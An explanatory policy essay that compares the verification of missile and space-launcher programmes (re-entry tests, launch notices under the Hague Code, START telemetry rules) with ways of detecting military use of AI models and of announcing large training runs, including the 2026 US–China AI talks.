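A 10% faster exhaust gives 10% more speed and, for a missile, about 20% more range. Extra propellant helps much less, because speed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the rocket's fuelled mass to its empty mass. Launcher designers therefore favour liquid oxygen, burned with hydrogen or kerosene, which gives a faster exhaust than solid fuel or liquids that can be stored at ordinary temperatures. But liquid oxygen boils away and is awkward to transport, so it is poorly suited to a missile on alert. By the end of the 1960s, the United States had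 retired its Atlas, Thor, Jupiter and Redstone missiles, all of which used liquid oxygen. The German V-2 was a mobile missile that used liquid oxygen, but its designers had no alternative, and oxygen supply was one of their main bottlenecks.

Observers can easily identify a rocket's propellants at a distance from the light of its exhaust, but Azcárate Ortega and Stefanovich conclude that fuel is not a reliable guide to a programme's purpose. Liquid oxygen is fairly good evidence that a rocket is not a modern missile. Solid fuel is only weak evidence that it is one, because space launchers such as Japan's Epsilon, Europe's Vega and India's Polar launcher also use solid motors for some or all of their stages.

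Re-entry tests are much stronger evidence of military purpose. A satellite launch tests the engines and guidance, but it doesn't show whether a warhead will stay stable during re-entry or whether its heat shield and electronics will survive. Iraq's Al Husayn missiles had serious trouble with re-entry in the 1991 Gulf War, and Zimmerman thought any missile builder would want to test the whole flight to avoid such surprises. Azcárate Ortega and Stefanovich add that a missile test range differs from a satellite launch range. It needs radars, seismic and acoustic sensors where the warhead lands, and sometimes ships that collect flight data. Engineers also recover the re-entry vehicles to examine them.

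A state can avoid some of this by firing a missile almost straight up, so that it comes down steeply and close to home. North Korea did so with its Hwasong-15 in November 2017. The flight could have supplied data on re-entry, but Azcárate Ortega and Stefanovich found no evidence that North Korea collected any.

Zimmerman suggested that an agreement could ban long flights between two points on Earth if the payload returns intact by any means other than a parachute. That would exempt most crew capsules and film canisters, which land by parachute. But it might ban spaceplanes, because they glide down to a runway. China has flown one successfully four times since 2020, according to Wright and Fetter, and the United States has its own. The rule would need another exemption for spaceplanes, and a weapons designer could try to exploit it.

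Finally, troops need to train with their missiles and commanders need to rehearse giving orders, much of it by radio. Zimmerman pointed out that listeners may recognise the pattern of radio traffic even if they cannot decipher the messages. Missile crews also need a launch site, usually a hardened silo, or a vehicle that carries, raises and launches the missile. According to Azcárate Ortega and Stefanovich, a flight test from such a vehicle is normally a reliable sign of a military programme.

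China's Kuaizhou rocket is an exception because it launches satellites at short notice from a vehicle. Its design comes from an intermediate-range missile, so the mobile launcher correctly indicates the rocket's origins but is misleading about the purpose of a satellite launch. The absence of silos and mobile launchers is some evidence that a programme is peaceful, although a state could build them later.

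### Iran's Simorgh

These signs mostly suggest that Iran's Simorgh launcher was not a missile in disguise. Its first stage uses four engines from the Shahab-3 missile, but Elleman argued that the rest of the design made sense only for satellites. The upper stages have low-thrust, long-burning engines, which suit a rocket building up horizontal speed, whereas a long-range missile has to climb higher and needs more powerful upper stages. Crews prepare the Simorgh over days or weeks on a fixed, known pad, where an enemy could easily destroy it. The first stage alone weighs more than 75 tonnes, too much for a practical mobile missile. Elleman thought Iran would need a new configuration and a dozen or more test flights to turn it into a dependable weapon.

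The Simorgh rocket also appears to lack the range to serve as an intercontinental nuclear missile. CSIS's *Simorgh*, a profile from a Washington research centre, cites an estimate that the rocket could carry 1,000 kg about 4,000 km. To reach 5,500 km, the usual minimum for an intercontinental missile, it could carry only about 100 kg, and even a small nuclear warhead typically weighs around 500 kg.

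In 2016, Jeffrey Lewis studied models of the Simorgh that Iran had displayed in public, looking for clues to its propellants. The proportions of the tanks suggested liquid oxygen, which would have made the rocket even less likely to be a missile. Lewis rightly wanted more evidence before deciding, because the same engines burn storable propellants in the Shahab-3. Measurements of the exhaust would be much better evidence than a display model.

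American intelligence agencies were more concerned. In a 2017 report quoted by CSIS, they concluded that progress in space "could shorten a pathway to an ICBM" (an intercontinental ballistic missile), with the Simorgh as a possible test bed. This is compatible with most of what Elleman wrote, which accepted that launches gave Iran's engineers useful experience but argued that it would not save them much time or money.

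North Korea's record supports Elleman. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Iran's Space Launch* recounts that the United States, Japan and South Korea spent years describing North Korea's Unha launcher as an intercontinental missile. The intercontinental missiles North Korea tested in 2017 were different designs, apparently using a powerful engine that had not appeared on the launcher, so anyone watching only the space programme would have missed them.

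### The solid-fuel launchers

Concerns about military use are harder to dismiss for Iran's newer launchers. In 2019 Elleman wrote that protests would be justified if Iran started using large solid-fuel boosters on its launchers or missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's analysis, from the same month, pointed to unused test stands near the city of Shahrud that were big enough to test solid motors for missiles of much longer range than those Iran was working on there. In *Iran’s Satellite and the IRGC Space Program*, Lewis and Hinz (2020) considered the military operator and new solid-fuel second stage the most important features of the Revolutionary Guards' Qased launcher.

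The Guards' next launcher, the Qaem-100, has three solid stages and put a satellite into orbit in January 2024. Several of Elleman's arguments about the Simorgh do not apply to it, because crews do not have to fuel it before launch and solid motors usually give high thrust for a short time, which suits a missile's upper stages.

But the Qaem-100 is a small rocket. Iran gave its payload as about 80 kg to a 500 km orbit. Wright and Fetter calculated that an American Minuteman III missile, which can carry 900 kg a distance of 10,000 km, could put about 510 kg into a very low orbit. If the same ratio held for the Qaem-100, it could carry only about 140 kg to intercontinental range. The ratio varies between rockets, so this estimate is very rough, but a 500 kg warhead looks far too heavy for it to carry that far. The bigger worry is that the same engineers could later build larger motors.

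Production figures alone do not establish a space programme's purpose. Kasapoglu's *Tehran Reloads* treats Iran's space programme as part of a pursuit of intercontinental missiles, and cites leaked intelligence that Iran imported tons of sodium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid fuel, in 2025. The amount would supply several hundred medium-range missiles. But Iran openly has such missiles, so the imports are weak evidence of what its space launchers are for. Long-range re-entry tests would be much better evidence. Iran's existing missiles give it experience of re-entry, but at lower speeds.

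The launch site may offer another clue. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian Space Agency head announces ongoing development in satellites, data* reports that the civilian agency expects to open a launch site at Chabahar, in the south-east, within months. If the Guards handed the Qaem-100 to civilian crews there, two of the military signs would disappear, but the solid motors would remain.

The official American estimate still describes an intercontinental missile as an option for Iran rather than an existing programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported in May 2025 that Iran could use its launchers to develop a "militarily viable" intercontinental missile by 2035 if it decided to, and projected a force of 60 (The Washington Times, 2026). In February 2026 President Trump told Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States, but two sources told Al-Monitor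 (2026) that the assessment had not changed.

### How often launchers have become missiles

Vaynman and Volpe found no recent case of a complete launcher becoming a missile, but motors and people have moved from launcher programmes to missile programmes, most clearly in India.

India's first satellite launcher, the SLV-3, reached orbit in July 1980. Its project leader, A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, moved to the defence research organisation in 1982 and took charge of India's missile programme. The Agni missile first flew in May 1989. Its first stage was a solid motor derived from the SLV-3's, but its second stage came from a short-range missile, and India had to develop a re-entry vehicle. A foreign analyst who judged the SLV-3 by its flights in 1980 would have correctly concluded that it was part of a real satellite programme. The warning signs came later, when Kalam moved to defence research and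 a version of the SLV-3's motor appeared in a military project.

Israel is harder to classify because it does not discuss its Jericho missiles. Outside analysts generally believe that the Jericho II came first and supplied the motors for the Shavit rocket, which launched Israel's first satellite in September 1988. Many also think that a later, longer-range Jericho drew on the Shavit. If so, technology moved both ways between the missiles and the launcher, which may be why accounts disagree about the direction.

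### When a launcher can deliver a weapon itself

A country with nuclear weapons might not need to convert a launcher. It could put a warhead into orbit and then use a small rocket to push it down onto a target before it completed a full orbit, a method called fractional orbital bombardment. The Soviet Union tested such a system, launched by a modified missile, between 1966 and 1971, and began dismantling it in 1982. A Chinese test in 2021 revived interest in the idea.

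Wright and Fetter worked out what would happen if an attacker disguised a warhead as a satellite. American warning staff classify a launch by its location, the type of rocket, the path of its ascent and the airspace notice published at least two days before. An attacker could copy all of these from an earlier satellite launch. The first clear warning would then come when a small rocket fired to bring the warhead down.

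In one example, a Russian Soyuz-2 copies a 2022 communications satellite launch and passes near Washington about half an hour after lift-off. A warhead could leave that orbit and hit the city in 2.7 minutes. Hitting the US nuclear command near Omaha as well would take longer, because those warheads would have to travel far to the side of the orbit. In the examples with a single Russian or Chinese launcher, the targets would get roughly seven to nine minutes' warning. Two launches from different sites, several hours apart, could cut this to about three to five minutes.

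The method is expensive in payload. Take a re-entry vehicle of 200 kg and a small rocket with an exhaust speed of 2.75 km per second that has to change its speed by 1.5 km per second. The rocket equation gives the starting mass:

200 kg × e^(1.5 / 2.75) ≈ 345 kg

That leaves out the small rocket's own structure. With it, Wright and Fetter put the total at 370 kg. Since reaching orbit already cuts the payload by more than 40%, a missile used this way could deliver less than a third of its normal load of re-entry vehicles. But large space launchers have capacity to spare. The Soyuz-2 could carry about a dozen of these weapons, enough to aim two at each of five command centres.

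Re-entry would be the attacker's main technical worry. The warhead would absorb 1.6 to 2 times as much heat as on an ordinary missile flight, over a period two to nine times as long. Neither Russia nor China is known to have tested long-range missiles on flattened paths that would produce similar heating, although Russia may still have useful data from the Soviet tests. Other countries would probably detect new tests. Wright and Fetter think an attacker might strike without testing, but only in a desperate crisis, when it already expected a nuclear strike.

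This is a problem for judging Russian or Chinese launches, but much less of one for judging Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. Production, training and launch sites may reveal whether a country has a missile force, but not what a particular rocket is carrying. No government has a proven technical way to tell whether a satellite in orbit carries a warhead.

### Looking for AI's re-entry vehicle

A general-purpose AI model is like the parts that civilian and military rockets share, so an outsider would want to look for what an army has to add to it. The possible additions are military training data, fine-tuning, hosting on classified networks, connections to weapons, and military tests, but an army can do useful work with a model that has only one or two of them.

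Hickey notes that fine-tuning data reveals more about a developer's aims than the huge, general dataset used for pre-training. But fine-tuning happens inside a data centre, with no outward sign of what the data contains. An army may also not need to fine-tune a model, because staff can give an ordinary model military documents along with their question, and the model can use them without any change to its weights.

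Outsiders sometimes learn of a system's military purpose because its developers publish their work. In 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, a system for military intelligence questions that they had fine-tuned from Llama, whose weights Meta had released publicly. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them on a copy in China.

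Military tests of an AI model are the closest match for a missile's flight tests, but they are much harder for outsiders to observe. Radars can track a re-entry vehicle because it has to fly through the atmosphere, while a model can run through thousands of simulated battles inside a data centre. Hickey also observes that developers often test civilian models openly, whereas armies usually test in secret.

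Weapons are easier to see, because a drone or an armoured vehicle has to move around outdoors during trials. Hickey notes that drones also tend to use smaller, faster models than office assistants do, but that models for planning or weapons research may not be smaller or faster.

A weapon's limits can also reveal its purpose. Hickey gives the example of America's Aegis missile defences, which Russia could tolerate in 2009 partly because they would have been of little use against Russian missiles. A more general AI model might work against new targets, so its owner would find it harder to reassure a rival by pointing to its limits.

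### What military use of commercial models has looked like

American military adoption of AI has been fairly public. In November 2024 Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use the Claude models on classified networks. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, which initially offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff.

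These announcements came early but were vague about what the armed forces would do with the models. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Outsiders had known for 14 months that Claude was available on classified networks but learned about this use only after the raid. The reports did not establish exactly what the model had done.

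Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its model weights. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology to carry out combat-support tasks on its own. A tender is evidence that somebody wants a system, and an arms maker's display is partly advertising, so neither proves that troops have a working version.

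Troop training, one of Zimmerman's better signs of military purpose, is weaker evidence for AI than for rockets. Soldiers who practise raising and firing a rocket are almost certainly preparing to use a missile, but those learning to use a chatbot may be preparing to write reports. GenAI.mil is evidence that the US military has adopted commercial models on a large scale, but not of whether it uses them for office work or targeting.

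The table gives a rough judgement of what an outsider could expect to see, and when.

| Sign | What might be visible from outside | How early |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and tenders | Company announcements, procurement notices | Often months before use, with few details |
| Classified hosting | Announcements of government versions, new secure buildings | Months or years before, without revealing the task |
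| Military data and fine-tuning | Usually nothing, unless researchers publish | Often after the work is finished |
| Military tests | Field exercises, but not tests inside a data centre | Before deployment, if at all |
| Connection to weapons | Trials of drones and vehicles | Before deployment, but the model inside may be unclear |
| Use in operations | Leaks, official statements, captured equipment | Usually afterwards |

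The most informative early signs of military AI use are therefore ones that governments and companies choose to publish. A country that wants to hide its military use of a commercial model can stop publishing tenders without making the model any less useful. A long-range missile is harder to hide because the country has to fly it to make it reliable, and others will probably notice.

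## Announcing launches and training runs in advance

Governments can ask each other to announce what they are about to do, instead of waiting for signs of a programme's purpose. A rule requiring announcements can cover every large rocket, whether missile or space launcher, so nobody has to decide what a rocket is for before applying it.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

The main agreement on announcing rocket launches in advance is the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, which began in November 2002 with 93 states. It is a political commitment, not a treaty. Before each launch or test flight of a ballistic missile or space launcher, a subscribing state sends the others a notice whose main items are the general class of rocket, the time window, the launch area and the planned direction. The notice does not have to describe the payload. Austria runs the contact point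 that passes on the notices, which are not public.

Subscribers also send an annual declaration that outlines their missile and launcher policies and gives the number and class of rockets they launched in the previous year. Other subscribers can compare that number with the notices they received. But both come from the same government, so a match shows only that its reports are consistent with each other.

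The Code has no inspectors, no sensors and no procedure for investigating a false notice. A state can choose to invite foreign observers to a launch site and decides how much they see. Subscribers with their own satellites and radars can check a notice privately, while the rest have to trust it, ask an ally or buy commercial images.

The Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025) counts 145 subscribers to the Hague Code of Conduct, including the United States, Russia and India. China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have not joined. Of the ten Middle Eastern states the study lists as having ballistic missiles, only Qatar and Türkiye have joined. Most subscribers have no long-range rockets to announce, so the total makes the Code look stronger than it is.

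The usual objection to joining the Code is that a state would become more open while its rivals, and armed groups with missiles, stayed secret. The Youth Group replies that the Code requires so little information that a state gives up almost nothing by joining, even if its rivals don't. That seems right, but requiring so little also limits what the other subscribers learn.

Compliance was poor at first, even among the largest subscribing states. The United States sent no launch notices under the Code until about 2010, and Russia suspended its own in 2008, complaining that others were not sending theirs. Both later took part, but the Code had no enforcement mechanism.

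### Notices between rivals

Agreements between two rivals tend to be narrower and more exact. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. They give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. They send these notices in a fixed format between two permanently staffed offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

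This channel has outlasted much of the rest of US–Russian arms control. When Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty in February 2023, it said it would keep sending the 1988 notices. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The agreement did not cover that type of missile, but Russia still warned the United States about half an hour beforehand. The warning did not protect Dnipro, but it made American officers less likely to mistake the launch for a nuclear attack.

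Russia and China signed their own agreement in 2009 and extended it for ten years in 2020. Unlike the 1988 agreement, it includes space launchers. It reportedly applies to missiles with a range above 2,000 km, and mainly to launches towards the other country. China has therefore agreed to exchange launch notices with one neighbour while staying out of the Code, which would require it to send them to well over a hundred states. India and Pakistan have also exchanged notices of ballistic missile tests since 2005, although Pakistan has not subscribed to the Code either.

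Nearly every launching state also publishes safety notices for pilots and sailors, at least for some launches, listing the areas to avoid and the hours of danger. Analysts can map the areas, and a row of them shows the rocket's direction and where its stages should fall. But a safety notice need not identify the rocket. When China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, the United States said it had received advance notice, but Japan said it had received only a maritime warning about falling space debris.

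Russia had proposed a more ambitious scheme in 1999, the Global Control System. States would have announced their launches to an international centre, which might also have monitored them. Countries that gave up missiles for delivering weapons of mass destruction would have received security assurances and help with peaceful space projects. Russia held two conferences on the idea, but the United States was unenthusiastic, and most governments turned to the draft that became the Hague Code. The Code kept the launch announcements but left out the monitoring and the rewards. This made it easier to join, but states such as Iran had little reason to.

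### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The four-stage Black Brant XII climbed to about 1,450 km, higher than a typical intercontinental missile flies, and landed near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, about 24 minutes after launch.

A Russian early-warning radar detected the rocket, which to the operators resembled a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Russian planners had long worried that an attack might begin with a single warhead exploding at high altitude to blind their radars before the main strike. The alert went up the chain of command, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to the military command, for the first time. Within minutes, tracking showed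 that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

Weeks earlier, Norway had sent written notice to about 30 countries, including Russia, but it never reached the radar crew. Accounts differ on where it stopped. The notice had gone through diplomatic channels, and the foreign ministry officials who handled such letters had no routine for passing them to a duty officer at a radar station.

The letter might not have been enough even if it had reached the operators. It gave a window of several weeks, so an operator would have had only minutes to connect a new track on the screen with an old letter. Andøya had launched hundreds of research rockets before, but most were much smaller, so the crew would have had reason to think this was something else. A short message on the day, giving the expected height and direction, would have helped far more than the letter.

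Some accounts describe the incident as one of the times the world came closest to nuclear war, but some specialists on Russian forces think that the warning system worked much as intended and that Yeltsin's remark was partly for show. Even if these specialists are right, a peaceful launch that Norway had announced set off an alert.

The 1988 agreement could not have prevented this, because it covered only American and Russian strategic missiles. In 1998 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to share early-warning data, and in 2000 their governments planned a joint centre in Moscow and a wider system of notices that included space launchers. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed the centre, and the two governments never built it.

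### What a notice adds to monitoring

Launch notices are most useful to governments that can also observe the launch. Kubiak (2021) points out in *Harnessing transparency potential for missile non-proliferation* that nobody can monitor the whole world all the time, so analysts have to choose where and when to look. A notice with a launch area and a time window lets them point a satellite or move a radar ship to the right place.

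Notices also build up a baseline of normal activity. Kubiak gives an example of what happens without one. Two former American officials said in 2021 that China conducted between 100 and 200 ballistic missile launches a year, and the public had no evidence with which to test the claim. China files no declarations under the Code, so there was no official number to compare it with either. (The Code's own records would not have settled the matter in public, because only subscribers see them.)

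A third benefit is that an unannounced launch becomes suspicious in itself. How suspicious it should be depends on how reliably honest states announce theirs. Suppose that peaceful operators announce 98% of their launches, while states hiding missile tests announce only 20%, under a false description. A hidden test is then 40 times as likely as a peaceful launch to go unannounced:

0.80 / 0.02 = 40

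If analysts initially think 5% of launches are hidden tests, and peaceful operators announce nearly all of their launches, a missing notice should raise the estimate for that launch to about 68%. But if peaceful operators announce only 60%, a missing notice is only twice as likely for a hidden test as for a peaceful launch, and the estimate rises only to about 10%. These figures are invented, but they show why careless reporting by honest states is a problem: it gives other states an innocent explanation for failing to announce a launch.

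Announcing a launch is weak evidence that its purpose is peaceful. North Korea sent maritime and aviation authorities the drop zones for its 2009 rocket, and the Security Council still condemned the launch. The attacker in Wright and Fetter's scenario, described earlier, would publish an ordinary airspace notice before putting a warhead into orbit.

### A notice for a training run

An AI version could require a notice for every training run above a set amount of compute, whatever its purpose. The table shows a completed notice for the run calculated earlier, which uses 50,000 chips for 69 days.

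| Field | Example entry | Closest item in a launch notice | Could another government check it from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company, and the owner of the chips if different | Launching state | Partly, from business records |
| Site | Location of each data centre | Launch area | Often, from satellite images |
| Chips | 50,000, with the model named | Class of rocket | Only roughly, from sales records and the size of the building |
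| Planned compute | 1.2 × 10^26 operations | None | Only by comparing it with the chips and dates |
| Dates | 1 March to 9 May | Time window | Perhaps, from electricity use |
| Intended users | The public, hospitals, a defence ministry | Direction of flight | No |

A rival can check three of these fields against one another, because the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run together determine the compute. If the developer declared the same chips and dates but only 3 × 10^25 operations, three-quarters of the capacity, or about 62 million chip-hours, would be unaccounted for. The reason might be innocent, such as breakdowns or other work on the same chips, but the rival would know to ask about the gap.

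The last field is the weakest. A developer may not know who will use a general-purpose model, and an army can obtain a copy years later. The developer would therefore need to update the notice whenever a new class of user received the weights, and no outside sensor could detect a skipped update. A rocket's direction, by contrast, is fixed soon after lift-off, and a radar can compare it with the notice.

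A training run is also less clearly a single event than a launch. Developers stop runs, restart them from saved weights, extend them when results are good and abandon them when they are not, so an agreement would have to define which changes need a new notice. There is more time to correct mistakes, though, because a run can last for weeks, whereas a false alarm about a rocket has to be cleared up in minutes.

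Companies would object that competitors could learn from a notice when a large model is coming, and that thieves or saboteurs could learn where to find it. The Hague Code's approach would probably address some of these concerns. A notice could give compute in broad bands, much as the Code uses general classes of rocket, and go to a confidential contact point. The site would remain sensitive, but a rival government probably already knows about the largest data centres.

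The bigger difficulty is that governments could infer little from the absence of a notice. Other states can see a rocket fly, so an unannounced launch is suspicious, but an unannounced training run may look like any other work in a data centre. Until governments can detect large runs independently, anyone who wants to hide one can simply not announce it.

### What the law already requires

The closest existing requirement to announce training runs in advance is in the European Union's AI Act. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold for the largest models, or of learning that a model will reach it. Developers plan such runs well ahead, and in guidelines from July 2025 the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main run starts, so the notice can come before most of the training.

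The notification has to contain the evidence that the model meets the threshold. The developer must also keep records of training time, compute, energy use and intended tasks, and hand them over if the Commission's AI Office asks. These requirements cover much of the table, but not the location of the chips. The information goes to a regulator, not to rival governments.

The 2023 US executive order came closer to requiring a launch notice. Companies had to report current and planned training of the largest models, along with the location and computing power of large clusters. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports on work planned for the next six months, but it had not finalized the rule when the order ended.

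California's law requires a company to publish a report later, when it releases a new frontier model, and the report must include the model's intended uses. China requires companies to register many of the AI services they offer to the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI don't cover research and development that isn't offered to the public, so a laboratory can train a model for internal use without registering it under those rules.

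All of these laws miss military work to some extent:

- The EU's military exemption also extends to AI used only for national security, but not to a model that a company sells to both the public and an army.
- The American order put its reporting duties on companies, without a general exception for defence contracts. A government laboratory training its own model would have had nothing to report under them.
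- California's law has no blanket military exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.
- The Chinese rules apply to services for the public, which excludes a model that only the armed forces use.

Lawmakers wrote these rules to protect consumers and the public, so the gaps are understandable, but the gaps leave out what arms control most needs to cover. The Hague Code is useful because it requires states to announce both missile and space launches. If it had exempted military rockets, a state could have avoided announcing a missile test by declaring the rocket military.

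### The US–China talks of 2026

In autumn 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither promised to announce training runs.

The United States made its proposal on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York, days before President Xi Jinping's state visit. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) described it as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

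After the summit, each government published its own list of results. The White House list, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese list, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has nearly the same wording but calls the technology AI throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had said the two sides agreed to use the new name.

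The difference in names may be harmless, but separate statements also left room for the dispute over North Korea's Leap Day deal. The more serious gap is that neither government had publicly defined a reportable incident as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Norway's letter shows that sending a message is not enough if nobody has arranged for the right people to receive it.

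Bessent also expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not mention either. The two governments planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). That could help them agree on what to measure, but either side could share its testing methods without revealing which models it has tested.

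Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope of the agreement is unclear from his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), because he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which is much narrower. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent described no obligation for either country to disclose which military systems use AI or how a human is involved.

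Launch notices give warning of planned events, unlike incident channels, which are used to report what has already gone wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union began by combining the two in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. They promised to warn each other of unexplained nuclear incidents and to announce missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. Only 17 years later did they agree on notices for all launches of strategic missiles.

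## Sharing flight-test data under the missile treaties

Telemetry, the measurements that a rocket radios to the ground as it flies, reveals much more about the rocket than a launch notice, which gives little beyond the time and place of the flight. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union intercepted each other's telemetry and argued over how much each side could hide. From the mid-1990s, the United States and Russia exchanged telemetry recordings under a treaty.

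### What telemetry reveals

Engineers rely on telemetry because they rarely get a test rocket back intact. If an engine fails, the record of pressures, temperatures and accelerations may be the only way to find out why. The rocket has to send most of this record during the flight, since an explosion could destroy anything stored on board. A rival with a ship, satellite or listening post in the right place can pick up the same signal.

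The rival wants telemetry because it helps show what the missile can do. Acceleration shows how fast the rocket is burning its propellant, and a sudden drop shows when a stage has burned out. Pump speeds and tank pressures help to identify the engines. Many long-range missiles also carry a small manoeuvring stage that releases several warheads one at a time, and telemetry can show each release.

Radars can measure acceleration too, though usually less precisely. Their measurements include the effect of gravity, which an onboard instrument does not register. If the instrument reads 15 m/s² while the rocket climbs straight up, the rocket is gaining speed at only about 5 m/s².

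### Working out a rocket's fuel from its acceleration

Suppose an analyst knows only that a rocket's first stage burned for 120 seconds, and that the acceleration rose from 15 to 45 m/s² in that time. The calculation is simple if the thrust was constant and the analyst ignores gravity and drag:

acceleration = thrust / mass

With constant thrust, the acceleration can triple only if the mass falls to a third. The stage therefore burned two-thirds of the rocket's starting mass in 120 seconds, or 1/180 of it each second. Thrust also equals the exhaust speed multiplied by the mass of propellant burned per second. Dividing both by the starting mass gives:

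15 m/s² = exhaust speed × 1/180 per second

exhaust speed = 15 × 180 = 2,700 m/s

Engineers often divide this figure by the strength of gravity, 9.81 m/s², to get the specific impulse, here about 275 seconds.

The result rules out hydrogen burned with oxygen, which gives an exhaust speed of roughly 3,600 m/s even at sea level and more in space. It does not distinguish solid fuel from storable liquids, because both can reach about 2,700 m/s. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen can also come close to that speed low in the atmosphere, so an acceleration record might not have settled Jeffrey Lewis's question of whether Iran's Simorgh used liquid oxygen.

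More readings would help test the assumptions. If the thrust was constant, the acceleration halfway through the burn should be 22.5 m/s². A different reading would mean the thrust varied, as it often does in solid motors because the burning surface changes shape. But engineers can design a solid motor with nearly constant thrust, so a reading of 22.5 m/s² would not prove the fuel was liquid.

Analysts can use similar reasoning to estimate a warhead's mass. Suppose the stage that releases the warheads pushes with constant thrust, and its acceleration rises from 2.0 to 2.5 m/s² after a release. This means its mass has fallen by a fifth. If the analyst estimates from other evidence that the stage and its load had a mass of 1,500 kg before the release, the released object had a mass of about 300 kg. Acceleration alone gives only proportions, so the analyst needs at least one mass or thrust figure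 from another source.

### The dispute over encryption

The 1979 SALT II treaty, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, made such estimates legally important. It classed a missile as "heavy" partly by its throw-weight, the useful mass it can deliver over a given range. It also allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile, and counted a modified missile as new if its throw-weight or certain other features changed by more than 5%.

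The Soviet Union encrypted more of its telemetry during the 1970s, and encrypted tests in 1978 held up the negotiations. Early in 1979, the United States also lost two listening posts in northern Iran after the revolution there. The negotiators compromised by allowing each side to encrypt its telemetry except where this impeded verification of the treaty. They did not list the measurements that verification required.

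The two governments soon disagreed about what the compromise meant. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that Soviet encryption was impeding verification. It also suspected that the missile known in the West as the SS-25 was a second new type, which the treaty prohibited. The Soviet Union said the missile was a permitted update of the older SS-13 and disputed the American figures for throw-weight. Unencrypted telemetry would have helped to resolve that kind of dispute.

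Soviet officials asked which measurements the United States was missing. American officials would not say, because the answer would have revealed what US listening posts could pick up and how analysts used it. This precaution was reasonable, but it let the Soviet Union claim not to know what to stop encrypting. Both countries had said they would respect SALT II, although the United States had never ratified it, and in 1986 the United States stopped observing its limits.

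### START I's rules on telemetry

The next treaty, START I, replaced this vague compromise with detailed rules. The two governments signed it in 1991, and it was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. Both sides needed good data on throw-weight because the treaty limited the total for each side's deployed long-range missiles to 3,600 tonnes. Throw-weight also affected how many warheads a new type of missile was counted as carrying.

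For most new types, that number could not be lower than 40% of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on the missile, rounded down. Take a missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kg and a re-entry vehicle of 150 kg:

0.40 × 2,000 / 150 = 5.3

The missile would count as carrying at least five warheads, even if it had flown with only one. If its owner had falsely declared a throw-weight of 1,400 kg, the minimum would have been three. The treaty also counted practice releases, in which the missile performed the maneuvers for releasing a warhead without releasing one.

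Article X of the *START Treaty* (US State Department) required each side to broadcast all measurements made on board during a test of a long-range missile. It prohibited "any activity that denies full access to telemetric information", including encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and "encapsulation", which means storing measurements in a capsule for later recovery.

The testing side also had to hand over recordings of the broadcast. The US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* set a deadline of 65 days after the test, up from 50 in the original text. The recordings came with a guide to the data format and an acceleration profile for every stage. The profiles had at least five readings a second and were accurate to within 0.1 m/s² where possible.

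The guide had to name the measurements and give their conversion factors only for data that revealed acceleration, the separation of stages or the release of re-entry vehicles. For other data, such as a pump's temperature, it showed where the number was in the data stream but not necessarily what it measured. Each side also chose which measurements to make, but it could not withhold the acceleration profile by measuring nothing. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the US government's explanation of the rules, notes that a country would then have to provide a profile based on its engineers' estimates.

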